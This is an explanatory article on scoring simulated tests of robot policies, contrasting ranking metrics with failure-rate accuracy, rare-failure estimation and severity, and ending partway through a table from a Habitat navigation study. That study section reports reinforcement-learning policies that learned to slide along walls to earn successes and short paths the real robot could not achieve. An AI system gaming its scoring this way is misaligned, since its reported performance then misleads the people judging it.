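# Ranking robot policies in simulation versus predicting how often they fail in reality

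## The two questions a simulated robot test can answer, and how each is scored

A robot policy is the program that decides what a robot does next. In most current research, it is a trained neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motion commands several times a second. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which also take a written instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". Developers increasingly use simulators to help measure how well a policy performs. A simulator is a computer model of the robot and its surroundings that gives the policy artificial camera images and calculates what its actions would do.

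Developers usually judge such a simulator by whether it ranks policies in the same order as trials on the real robot do. A correct ranking is useful, but it doesn't show how often a given policy will fail.

### Trials, success rates and failure probabilities

A trial is one attempt at a task from some starting arrangement, and testers must define success beforehand. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated tests for two-armed robots, uses a typical rule in which a trial succeeds as soon as the robot meets the task's criterion within a time limit of one or three minutes. On the real robot, an operator judges success using a fixed rubric, while in simulation a short program checks the state of the objects. These two ways of judging success have to match before any other comparison between simulation and reality means much.

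The success rate is the number of successes S divided by the number of trials N. It estimates q, the share of trials in which the policy would succeed if they continued indefinitely under a stated distribution of objects, positions and lighting. The failure probability, p = 1 − q, is defined for that distribution, and the same policy can have very different failure probabilities on a tidy laboratory bench and in a cluttered kitchen. Tail failures are failures that are rare under the conditions of use, often because they need an unusual situation, and they may be severe. A short run of ordinary trials will probably contain none of them.

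The estimate is noisy. Nishizawa and colleagues ran 20 real trials for each policy on each task in each scene, a fairly normal number in this field, so one different outcome changes the measured success rate by five percentage points. For a policy whose true success rate is 0.80, the standard deviation of a 20-trial estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09.

More trials would help, but real trials are slow. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, describe what they involve for surgical policies on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Staff calibrate the robot and cameras for each task, reset the scene by hand after every run, and do the runs one at a time because few robots are available. Cable-driven arms vary, so a second laboratory may not reproduce the first one's result. Tests on tissue also involve ethics committees and insurance.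 Their own comparison was limited to three policies at two stages of training on four suturing tasks, but with ten trials each it still took 240 real runs.

A policy meant for many tasks needs tests on many tasks, as Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common laboratory set-ups for robot arms. Once such a copy exists, an extra trial takes almost no effort, and a developer can test lighting conditions or object positions that would take weeks to arrange by hand. Nishizawa and colleagues were able to run 80 simulated trials for every 20 real ones. Building the copy takes most of the effort, which is one reason Li and colleagues aimed for scenes that are realistic enough rather than exact.

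To evaluate a simulator, its developers still need some real trials for comparison. The cleanest kind is the paired trial, in which the same policy runs once in reality and once in simulation from matched starting conditions. Zbinden and colleagues, for example, recorded the first camera frame of each real run and started the simulated run from that frame.

### Choosing a policy and certifying one

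A laboratory choosing which of two versions of a policy to install only needs to know which is better. Nishizawa and colleagues name this decision as a practical use of simulation, and they write that what matters for it is whether the simulator preserves the real ranking. Li and colleagues want a signal that tells researchers whether a change improved a policy, so a policy that beats another on the real robot should also beat it in simulation. Both uses require ranking agreement, which means that simulation and reality put the same policies in the same order of success rate. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still meet this requirement.

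The other decision is whether a single policy fails rarely enough to deploy. Someone sets a limit on the failure probability, based on the consequences of a failure, and then looks for evidence that the policy stays below it. Showing that the policy fails less often than another doesn't help, because both may be over the limit or both under it. A simulator can inform this decision only if it has failure-rate agreement, meaning that a policy's failure probability is nearly the same in simulation as in reality.

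A factory trial from November 2026 illustrates the second decision. That month, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced as the company's most capable. Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in designated containers with 96% success. That figure came from real proof-of-concept trials, not a simulator.

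If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets a day gets about 40 wrong. Whether a factory can accept that depends on the consequences of each failure, which the success rate doesn't measure. A technician who spots an empty slot loses a few seconds, but a wrong bracket that ends up in a car is more serious.

The number of trials behind the figure also matters. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), noted that Google had not disclosed the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 trials or 960 in 1,000. A policy with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 27% chance of succeeding in at least 24 of 25 trials, but would essentially never succeed in at least 960 of 1,000.

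Google's announcement also included a comparison with earlier models. Gasgoo reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% across more than 200 tasks. That is nearly all someone needs to choose between the old model and the new one, but it is of little use to someone who has to keep failures below a limit. A 30% gain could be a rise from 0.50 to 0.65, which leaves a failure probability of 0.35, or from 0.74 to 0.96, which leaves 0.04.

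Most people who build these simulators claim only that the simulators help with choosing between policies. Li and colleagues write that they do not mean to replace real evaluation, and Zbinden and colleagues keep real evaluation as the final validation step. Nishizawa and colleagues say they do not claim that their benchmark matches absolute success rates. The scores these groups report mostly reflect this limited aim, so it helps to know which decision each score is meant to inform.

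### Scores for the order

Take three invented policies, A, B and C, with known real success rates, and two invented simulators, X and Y.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

X ranks the policies in the right order, but Y reverses A and B. In the formulas below, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ is its simulated success rate, N is now the number of policies, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages of Rᵢ and Sᵢ over all policies.

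**Pearson correlation** (r) measures how closely the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie on a straight line:

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

r ranges from −1 to 1. For X, every simulated rate is 0.30 below the real one, so the simulated and real rates deviate from their averages by the same amounts and r = 1. For Y, the numerator is about 0.0367 and the denominator is about 0.0467, so r ≈ 0.79.

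**Spearman correlation** (ρ) is the same formula applied to the ranks, first, second, third, in place of the rates. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's real rank and its simulated rank. X scores 1. In Y two policies are each one place off, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Li and colleagues were unhappy with both. Their first complaint about Pearson is that r reaches 1 only when the points lie on a straight line, which choosing a policy does not require. For example, a harsh simulator might give A, B and C success rates of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04. The order is right, but r is about 0.78, slightly lower than for Y, which reverses the top two policies.

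Their second complaint is that r becomes unstable when the policies perform about equally well. Suppose three policies succeed in 16, 17 and 18 of 20 real trials, and a simulator gives them success rates of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Then r = 1. If three of the 60 real trials had gone differently, with one more success for the first policy and two more failures for the third, the real rates would be 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80, and r would drop to −0.87 even though the simulator had not changed. A difference that small could easily happen by chance.

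Spearman correlation doesn't assume a linear relationship, but it still has the second problem, because ranks don't show how far apart policies are. Swapping two adjacent policies lowers the score by the same amount whether their real success rates differ by one percentage point or forty. A developer cares a great deal about the forty-point mistake and hardly at all about the one-point mistake, which may be noise in the real trials.

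So Li and colleagues proposed the **mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV), which weighs each mistake in the order by its size in real performance. For a pair of policies i and j, the rank violation is

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality disagree on whether i scores below j, and 0 otherwise

and the score averages the worst violation of each policy:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

MMRV runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. X has no violations and scores 0. In Y, A and B are out of order and their real rates differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10, C contributes 0, and MMRV is 0.20/3 ≈ 0.067. If Y had swapped B and C instead, Spearman would still be 0.5, but MMRV would double to 0.133, because the real rates of B and C differ by 0.20. In the 60-trial example, where r fell from 1 to −0.87, MMRV rises only from 0 to 0.05.

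MMRV is fairly straightforward to interpret when choosing a policy. A developer who trusted Y would install B and get a real success rate of 0.80 when 0.90 was available. That loss of 0.10 equals the violation between the two policies.

The comparison in the formula is strict ("scores below"), so when a simulator gives the same score to two policies that really differ, the violation counts only for the worse one. A useless simulator that gave A, B and C the same score would get (0 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3 ≈ 0.13, half the 0.27 of a simulator that completely reversed their order. Ties are common enough for this to matter when success rates come from ten or twenty trials.

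**Pairwise ranking accuracy**, the main score of Nishizawa and colleagues, treats ties more severely. It is the share of policy pairs for which the simulator picks the same winner as reality:

accuracy = (number of pairs with (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) > 0) / (number of pairs with Rᵢ ≠ Rⱼ)

A tie in simulation makes the product zero, so it counts as wrong. Pairs that tie in reality have no winner, so they are left out. X gets 3 out of 3, Y gets 2, and the useless simulator gets 0. Nishizawa and colleagues compared two policies at a time, one pair for each combination of scene and task. This is probably the most natural score for a choice between two candidates. Like Spearman, it does not depend on how much worse a wrongly chosen policy would be.

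### Scores for the rates

All four scores above concern several policies at once. With a single policy there is no order to get right, and Pearson's r does not exist for a single point. Two simpler scores deal with the distance between simulated and real success rates. **Mean absolute error** (MAE) is the average size of that distance, and **mean bias error** (MBE) is its average with the sign kept:

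MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |Sᵢ − Rᵢ|

MBE = (1/N) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

Using failure probabilities instead of success probabilities leaves the absolute error unchanged and only reverses the sign of the bias, because (1 − Sᵢ) − (1 − Rᵢ) = −(Sᵢ − Rᵢ).

For X the three errors are all −0.30. For Y they are −0.40, −0.20 and −0.30. The full set of scores is then:

| Score | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | 1 | 0.79 |
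| Spearman ρ | 1 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | 0 | 0.067 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean bias error | −0.30 | −0.30 |

X scores perfectly on every measure of ranking and Y does not, but they score equally badly on both measures of failure-rate accuracy. Policy A fails one time in ten in reality and four times in ten in X. If the limit for deployment were a failure probability of 0.15, A would qualify, but anyone who relied on X's failure rates would reject it along with the other two policies.

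An error of 0.30 is realistic. Nishizawa and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 31 percentage points in a simulator that ranked the policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons. They add that neither score can replace the other.

The sign of the bias matters more for certifying a policy than for choosing between policies. X is pessimistic, which leads people to reject good policies, whereas an optimistic simulator leads them to use bad ones. Zbinden and colleagues found a mean bias error of +0.14 in their surgical simulator, a video model that generates the camera images frame by frame. In some of its false successes, the needle snapped into a gripper that had not lined up with it. A mean bias near zero doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because errors of +0.30 on one policy and −0.30 on another average to zero even though the mean absolute error is 0.30.

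## Why a correct ranking leaves the failure rate open

In the invented example, Simulator X ranked the policies perfectly even though its success rates were 30 percentage points too low for every policy. The same could happen with other numbers, because a correct ranking puts almost no limit on the policies' actual failure rates. This matters most for policies that rarely fail and for failures that do damage.

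### Ranking scores ignore the scale

Suppose each policy's simulated success rate Sᵢ is a function g of its real success rate Rᵢ, and a higher real rate always gives a higher simulated one. Then Sᵢ < Sⱼ exactly when Rᵢ < Rⱼ, so every policy keeps its rank and Spearman correlation is 1. No pair is out of order, so every rank violation is 0 and MMRV is 0. This holds for any such g, whether it halves every success rate, squares it, or squeezes all of them into the range between 0.98 and 0.99.

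Pearson correlation requires a straight line, but any rising line will do. If Sᵢ = a + bRᵢ with b > 0, then Sᵢ − S̄ = b(Rᵢ − R̄), and the formula becomes

r = b Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / √[ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × b² Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ] = 1

If a policy's probability of success in simulation is Sᵢ = a + bRᵢ, where Rᵢ is its real probability of success, then Pearson, Spearman and MMRV are all perfect for any a and any positive b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the simulated failure probability is 1 − Sᵢ = 0.1(1 − Rᵢ), a tenth of the real one. Policies A, B and C, which really fail in 10%, 20% and 40% of trials, would fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of simulated trials. If the limit for deployment were 5%, all three would pass in simulation even though their real failure rates exceed it.

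The same problem arises in medicine with models that predict a patient's risk. Medical researchers call a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients discrimination, and the match between predicted and observed probabilities calibration. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of two patients with predicted risks of 7% and 1% and observed risks of 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but both predictions are too low by a factor of ten. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other measure of performance.

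Bland and Altman (1986) made the same complaint about Pearson correlation in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using two different meters. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, but the smaller meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it, differences too large for clinical use. They explained that points on any straight line give perfect correlation, but two instruments agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal.

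Some robotics papers overstate what Pearson's r measures. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes it as capturing "score-level calibration", and *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated scenes, uses the phrase "score-level agreement". But r measures only how closely the points fit a straight line, so it can be high even when the simulated scores are far from the real ones. *A Practical Recipe* elsewhere uses the more accurate phrase "linear agreement".

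Some coefficients do check for equality. Zbinden and colleagues used one, the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, to compare human and automatic labels of their surgical trials. It falls when one rater consistently scores higher than the other. To compare simulated with real success rates, they used Pearson and MMRV and added the mean bias error, which does detect a constant shift.

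*A Practical Recipe* also scores how badly a change of conditions hurts each policy. A condition with success rate S gets a score of (best − S)/(best − worst), where best and worst are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across conditions, so the score runs from 0 in the policy's best condition to 1 in its worst. The formula is meant to remove the scale, so a policy with real success rates of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.85 in three conditions gets the same scores (0, 0.2 and 1) as a policy with rates of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.10. The score can therefore show in which condition a policy does worst, but not how often it fails there.

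One comparison shows how much simulated success rates can differ from real ones even when the simulator ranks the policies correctly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports the success rates of five models in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, before and after the researchers repaired its physics engine. They also tested the models on a real robot. Each success rate below comes from 100 simulated trials or 30 real ones.

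| Model | Success on the real robot | Success in RoboTwin before the repair | Success in RoboTwin after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 77% | 86% | 98% |
| LingBot-VLA | 70% | 82% | 95% |
| HyVLA | 67% | 90% | 94% |
| StarVLA | 33% | 60% | 71% |

The repair made the simulator better for choosing a model, but no better for predicting how often that model would fail. The released version ranked HyVLA first, although the model came fourth on the robot. The repair raised the Spearman correlation with the real ranking from 0.40 to 0.97. But it also raised every simulated success rate, and these were already too high. The mean absolute error, calculated from the table, grew from 16 to 26 percentage points. After the repair, the best model fails in 2% of simulated trials, compared with 20% on the robot. Some of that difference may come from the tasks,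 since the researchers used five in simulation and three on the robot.

The table also illustrates another warning from Bland and Altman, that correlation depends on the range of values in the sample. For the released version, r is 0.94 across all five models, despite the serious mistake about HyVLA. This high correlation comes mostly from StarVLA, which is far weaker than the rest in both simulation and reality. Without it, r falls to 0.10.

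### What a small error guarantees

Failure-rate agreement does give some protection to the order. Suppose every simulated success rate is within e of the real one, so that |Sᵢ − Rᵢ| ≤ e for every policy, and suppose the simulator fails to put policy i above policy j although i is really better. Then Sᵢ ≤ Sⱼ, and so

Rᵢ ≤ Sᵢ + e ≤ Sⱼ + e ≤ Rⱼ + 2e

When simulation ranks two policies in the wrong order, the real gap between them is at most 2e, so no rank violation can exceed 2e. MMRV is an average of these violations, so it can't exceed 2e either. For the same reason, if a developer installs the policy with the highest simulated success rate, the best available policy can be at most 2e better in reality.

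This guarantee applies only to MMRV. If three policies have real success rates of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 and a simulator gives them 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, no error is larger than 0.02, but the order is reversed and both correlations are −1. MMRV is about 0.017, under the limit of 0.04. A developer who chose the simulator's top policy would lose only two percentage points of real success, so MMRV is the more sensible measure here.

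*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a simulator with small errors in practice. Across 90 matched sessions, the success rates predicted by its simulator, HF-WM, differed from the real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average. MMRV was not quite zero, because HF-WM predicted a tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success. That is typical of what happens when the errors are small: the only mistakes left in the order are between policies that perform almost equally well. (The bound depends on the largest error, though, and an average of 2.41 points doesn't rule out a larger error on one policy.)

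However, a perfect ranking score doesn't guarantee any bound on e below 1. Policies with real success rates of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 could have simulated rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. MMRV would be 0 and r would be 1, even though every simulated rate would be off by 0.96.

### Policies that rarely fail

Li and colleagues' MMRV weights each ranking mistake by the difference between the two policies' real success rates, so mistakes among reliable policies count for little. If every policy succeeds in more than 99% of real trials, any two success rates differ by less than 0.01, and MMRV stays below 0.01 however the simulator ranks the policies.

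A simulator that returned one constant for every policy would pass this test. Because it never places one policy below another, each policy's largest violation is its distance from the best policy, and the average of these distances is

MMRV = R_max − R̄

where R_max is the best real success rate. For policies A, B and C, this gives about 0.13, which at least looks like a poor score. For policies that all succeed more than 99% of the time, it is less than 0.01.

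Even a complete reversal scores well. Here are four invented policies:

| Policy | Real failure probability | Simulated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| E | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| F | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| G | 0.9% | 0.01% |

MMRV is 0.0077, about a ninth of Simulator Y's score, which resulted from swapping two policies. The mean absolute error is also low, at 0.0065. But a developer who trusted this simulator would install G, which fails 90 times as often as D. If the robot handles 100,000 objects a year, it would fail 900 times instead of 10.

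The problem is that both scores subtract one success rate from another. A difference of one percentage point hardly matters between policies that fail 30% and 31% of the time, but if two policies fail 0.01% and 1.01% of the time, one fails about 100 times as often as the other. People who study rare failures therefore usually work with ratios. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) judges an estimate p̂ of a small accident probability p by its relative error, |p̂/p − 1|. By that measure, the simulated failure probability of D is wrong by a factor of 90.

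A Spearman correlation of −1 would expose the reversal here, but computing it requires measuring the real-world order first. If testers gave D and G 20 real trials each, there is an 83% chance that both would succeed every time. They would then tie at 100%, leaving no real-world ranking to compare with the simulated one.

Running many trials in simulation doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of a program that kept a simulated humanoid standing. They started each version from random positions and counted its falls. By the end, 36 of the 50 versions had never fallen, so the test could not rank them. The fully trained program typically fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so even in 300,000 attempts it would have had a more than 5% chance of never falling.

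### A rare hazard inside an average

A success rate is an average over all the conditions in which a policy runs. A simulator can estimate it almost correctly and still be badly wrong about one rare condition, which may cause most of the failures.

Take two new policies, again called A and B, for a robot arm that clears tables. In 0.1% of runs, a drinking glass stands in the arm's path. Real cameras barely pick it up, but the simulator draws it like any other cup, so simulated runs with the glass are no harder than the rest. Policy A fails in 0.01% of ordinary runs and 80% of runs with the glass. Policy B fails in 0.1% of ordinary runs and 20% of runs with the glass. Their real failure probabilities are

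A: 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.80 ≈ 0.0009

B: 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0012

Over 100,000 runs, that works out as follows, rounded to whole failures:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures in ordinary runs | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures in runs with the glass | 80 | 20 |
| All real failures | 90 | 120 |
| Simulated failures | 10 | 100 |

Simulation and reality both rank A first, so every ranking score is perfect, and the mean absolute error is only 0.0005. But A fails nine times as often in reality as in simulation, while B fails 1.2 times as often, so no single correction factor would fix both. When the glass is present, A fails four times as often as B, reversing the ranking.

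Ordinary validation would almost certainly miss this. If testers ran each policy 20 times on the real robot, there would be a 96% chance that the glass would not appear in any of the 40 runs. They would probably see 40 successes, consistent with the nearly 100% success rate in simulation.

The ranking also depends on how often the glass appears. If it appeared in slightly more than 0.15% of runs instead of 0.1%, as it might in a kitchen with more glassware, B would be the better policy overall, although neither policy had changed. This is why O'Kelly and colleagues define the probability of an accident under a base distribution, a model of how often each road condition and each kind of behaviour by other drivers occurs. They say that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that this distribution can be estimated. To test a self-driving car, they trained models of human drivers on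 recordings of real highway traffic.

Solving this problem with more trials of the usual kind would take a great many runs. With N random runs and a true failure probability p, the typical relative error of the estimate is √[(1 − p)/(Np)], a formula given by O'Kelly and colleagues. For policy A, reducing that error to 10% takes about 111,000 real runs. But if someone already suspects that the glass causes failures, ten runs per policy with a glass in place would be very informative, because A would fail about eight times and B about twice.

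Testers can turn such deliberately hard runs back into an overall failure probability. The method is importance sampling. They run a rare condition more often than it really occurs, and count each result in proportion to how much they have exaggerated its frequency:

p̂ = (1/n) Σₜ WₜCₜ, with Wₜ = (real frequency of the condition in run t) / (its frequency in the test)

Here n is the number of runs, and Cₜ is 1 if run t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of 1,000 runs of policy A include the glass. About 400 of those 500 fail, and each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, which makes 0.8. The ordinary runs add about 0.1 on average, so the estimate comes to 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009, the true value. (In practice, testers would run more ordinary trials, because a failure in one of them would count as about 2.)

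Uesato and colleagues had no list of hazards, so they trained a neural network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The final program failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used earlier, clumsier versions, which had failed often and in related ways. Starting from positions the network picked, they typically found a fall within 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000. In the test with 50 versions, the version they chose with this approach was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. They acknowledge that the approach would not be enough if the final program failed in ways that none of the earlier versions had.

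That is a large gain, but they estimated the failure probability in the simulator. In the glass example, such a search would find nothing, however long it ran, because the simulated glass is harmless. *A Practical Recipe* makes the related point that when lighting, layout or wording changes, a simulator may rank policies correctly on average "but still induce unrealistic failure modes".

### Frequency and severity

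Even a perfectly accurate failure probability would not measure how bad the failures are. A robot that closes its gripper on empty air and a robot that sweeps a glass onto the floor each count as one failure. If failures of type k occur with probability pₖ and do damage cₖ, the failure probability is Σₖ pₖ, while the average damage per run is Σₖ pₖcₖ.

If an ordinary failure does one unit of damage and a broken glass does 100, then over 100,000 runs of each of policies A and B above, A does 10 + 80 × 100 = 8,010 units of damage and B does 100 + 20 × 100 = 2,100. A does almost four times as much damage as B even though it fails less often.

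A policy can shove other objects aside or force a cabinet door and still get a perfect success rate, as Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboPRO*, a simulated benchmark of household tasks in cluttered rooms. Some earlier safety benchmarks count contacts, but in them moving a cup two millimetres counts the same as knocking it off the table.

RoboPRO therefore records a collision only if another object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6°), or if the robot presses on furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. Its hard success rate is the share of runs that finish the task without any such event. These thresholds exclude harmless touches, but a cup that slides 2 cm still counts the same as one that smashes.

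*MANIGUARD* (2026), another safety benchmark for robot manipulation, sorts runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. It also reports a separate rate for irreversible violations. A policy that never touches anything will have many safe failures, so the benchmark also reports how often a policy engages with the task.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) handles the same difficulty by dividing the number of violations by the number of situations in which the rule applied. A robot that rarely picks anything up has few chances to drop something, so a raw count of drops would make it look safer than it is. The rules cover the order of events as well as collisions. For instance, a robot that handles raw meat and then a clean bowl has broken a hygiene rule even if the meal ends up where it should. Tests of seven robot models in two simulators showed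 that higher task success did not necessarily mean safer behaviour. A ranking by success rate may therefore differ from a ranking by safety, even when both come from the same simulated runs.

Ranking policies by damage is also statistically harder than ranking them by success. In *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, Glynn and Juneja (2015) studied procedures for finding the option with the highest average. They proved that if the values have no known upper limit, then for a broad class of distributions, any procedure that guarantees even a modest probability of choosing correctly needs infinitely many samples on average. The same reasoning applies to finding the policy with the least average damage. However many low-damage runs a policy has, a failure that has not happened yet could be severe enough to make its average the worst. A known limit on the possible damage removes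 this problem, and success rates always have such a limit because each run counts as 0 or 1.

### When the order is enough

None of these problems matters much to a developer choosing among policies with clearly different success rates. *A Practical Recipe* defends ranking by arguing that "model selection is fundamentally a relative decision", which seems right. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), for instance, Google's video model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

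The ranking can also be correct when the simulator's errors are fairly large. A simulator can reverse two policies only if its errors on them differ by at least the real gap between them. For policies that really succeed 80% and 50% of the time, it would have to favour the worse one by at least 30 points. An equal bias on both, however large, does not affect the order. A hazard that occurs in one run in a thousand can shift each success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is small compared with failure rates this high. Severity could still matter if one policy were unusually destructive, but a laboratory comparing prototypes under supervision can often accept that risk.

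A laboratory also needs far fewer trials to rank two policies than to estimate their success rates precisely. Glynn and Juneja note that the chance of picking the wrong option falls exponentially with the number of samples, while the error in each estimated average shrinks only with the square root of that number. With 20 trials for each of the two policies, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is about 2%. With 80 trials each, it falls to about 0.002%, while the typical error in each estimated success rate only halves, from about 0.09 to 0.045 for the better policy.

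How quickly trials settle the ranking depends on the gap between the policies' success rates. The chance of a wrong ranking falls exponentially as trials are added, but about 26 times more slowly for policies at 99.9% and 99.1% than for policies at 80% and 50%. A comparison that needs 20 trials per policy in the second case therefore needs more than 500 in the first. More simulated trials remove only random error. If the simulator favours the wrong policy, more trials make the wrong ranking look more certain.

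## Indoor navigation in Habitat, 2019 to 2020

*Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?* (2019), a study of indoor navigation, strongly influenced the practice of scoring robot simulators by correlation. Kadian, Truong and colleagues argued that developers should judge a simulator mainly by whether a policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot, and not by how realistic the simulator looks. They tested Habitat, a simulator that gives a policy photorealistic views of building interiors. Researchers had competed earlier that year in a Habitat contest held entirely in simulation, and nobody knew whether its results would hold on a real robot.

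### A laboratory and its copy

The robot's task is to reach a point given as a distance and a direction. At each step the policy picks one of four actions: turn left 30°, turn right 30°, move forward 25 cm, or stop. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps.

Kadian and colleagues set up cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in an easy, a medium and a hard arrangement. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They also wrote software that let researchers switch the same policy code between the simulated robot and a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, by changing one line.

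The researchers compared nine policies, all trained only in simulation. Some used a depth camera, some colour images, and some depth that a second network estimated from colour images. Each policy drove five routes in each of the three arrangements, three times in reality and three times in Habitat. The 405 real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total. The simulated runs took less than a minute.

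The LoCoBot located itself with a laser scanner, which was also used to judge whether each run had succeeded. The scanner's position estimates were off by about 7 cm on average. That was accurate enough for most runs, but a run could be scored wrongly if the robot stopped close to the 20 cm limit.

Besides the success rate, they used a score that rewards short routes, called **success weighted by path length** (SPL):

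SPL = (1/n) Σₜ zₜ Lₜ / max(Dₜ, Lₜ)

Here n is the number of runs, zₜ is 1 if run t succeeds and 0 otherwise, Lₜ is the length of the shortest route, and Dₜ is the distance the robot travelled. A successful run along the shortest route counts as 1, a successful run along a route twice as long counts as 0.5, and a failure counts as 0.

The **Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient** (SRCC) measures the simulator itself. It is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, with one point for each policy, where the scores can be either success or SPL. Because it is a Pearson correlation, it ignores any constant shift or change of scale in the scores.

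### Policies that slid along walls

The SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success under the 2019 contest settings, which were changed only to match the robot's size, camera and turning angle. Habitat put nine of the 36 possible pairs of the nine policies in the wrong order by SPL.

The second figure is very low because all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in Habitat, while their success rates on the robot varied widely. A developer looking at the simulated results would have had no reason to prefer one of those eight policies to another.

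The main cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat moved it to the free spot nearest the place it was trying to reach, so the robot slid along the wall instead of stopping. Video games do this because it makes a character easier to steer, and several other research simulators did it by default. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it when it touches something.

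The policies were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Some learned to cut corners by driving into them and sliding around. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall, so a slide could produce a path shorter than any route a real robot could take. Habitat therefore counted runs as successful, and often as efficient, despite collisions that would have stopped a real robot.

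Habitat overestimated SPL by an average of 0.16 for the three policies trained with sliding switched on, and by 0.08 for the other six. Subtracting a constant from every simulated score would not have corrected this error, because its size depended on what each policy had learned to do.

### Tuning the simulator for correlation

Kadian and colleagues then treated the design of the simulator as an optimisation problem. They kept the policies and the real results fixed and looked for the simulator settings θ that gave the highest correlation:

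maximise over θ: r(S₁(θ), …, S₉(θ); R₁, …, R₉)

They tested the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven strengths of random error in the robot's movements, from none to the full amount that other researchers had measured on a LoCoBot. Of the 22 combinations, the best had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the SRCC to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and reduced the number of reversed pairs from nine to five.

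They plotted the success rates without giving the numbers, but they listed the SPL of every policy. In this table, "full noise" means that a policy was trained with the full movement error.

| Input | Training | SPL on the robot | SPL in Habitat before tuning | SPL in Habitat after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Full noise, no sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Full noise, no sliding | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
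| Depth camera | No noise, sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Colour | No noise, sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth camera | Half noise, no sliding | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No noise, sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | Half noise, no sliding | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour | Full noise, no sliding | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
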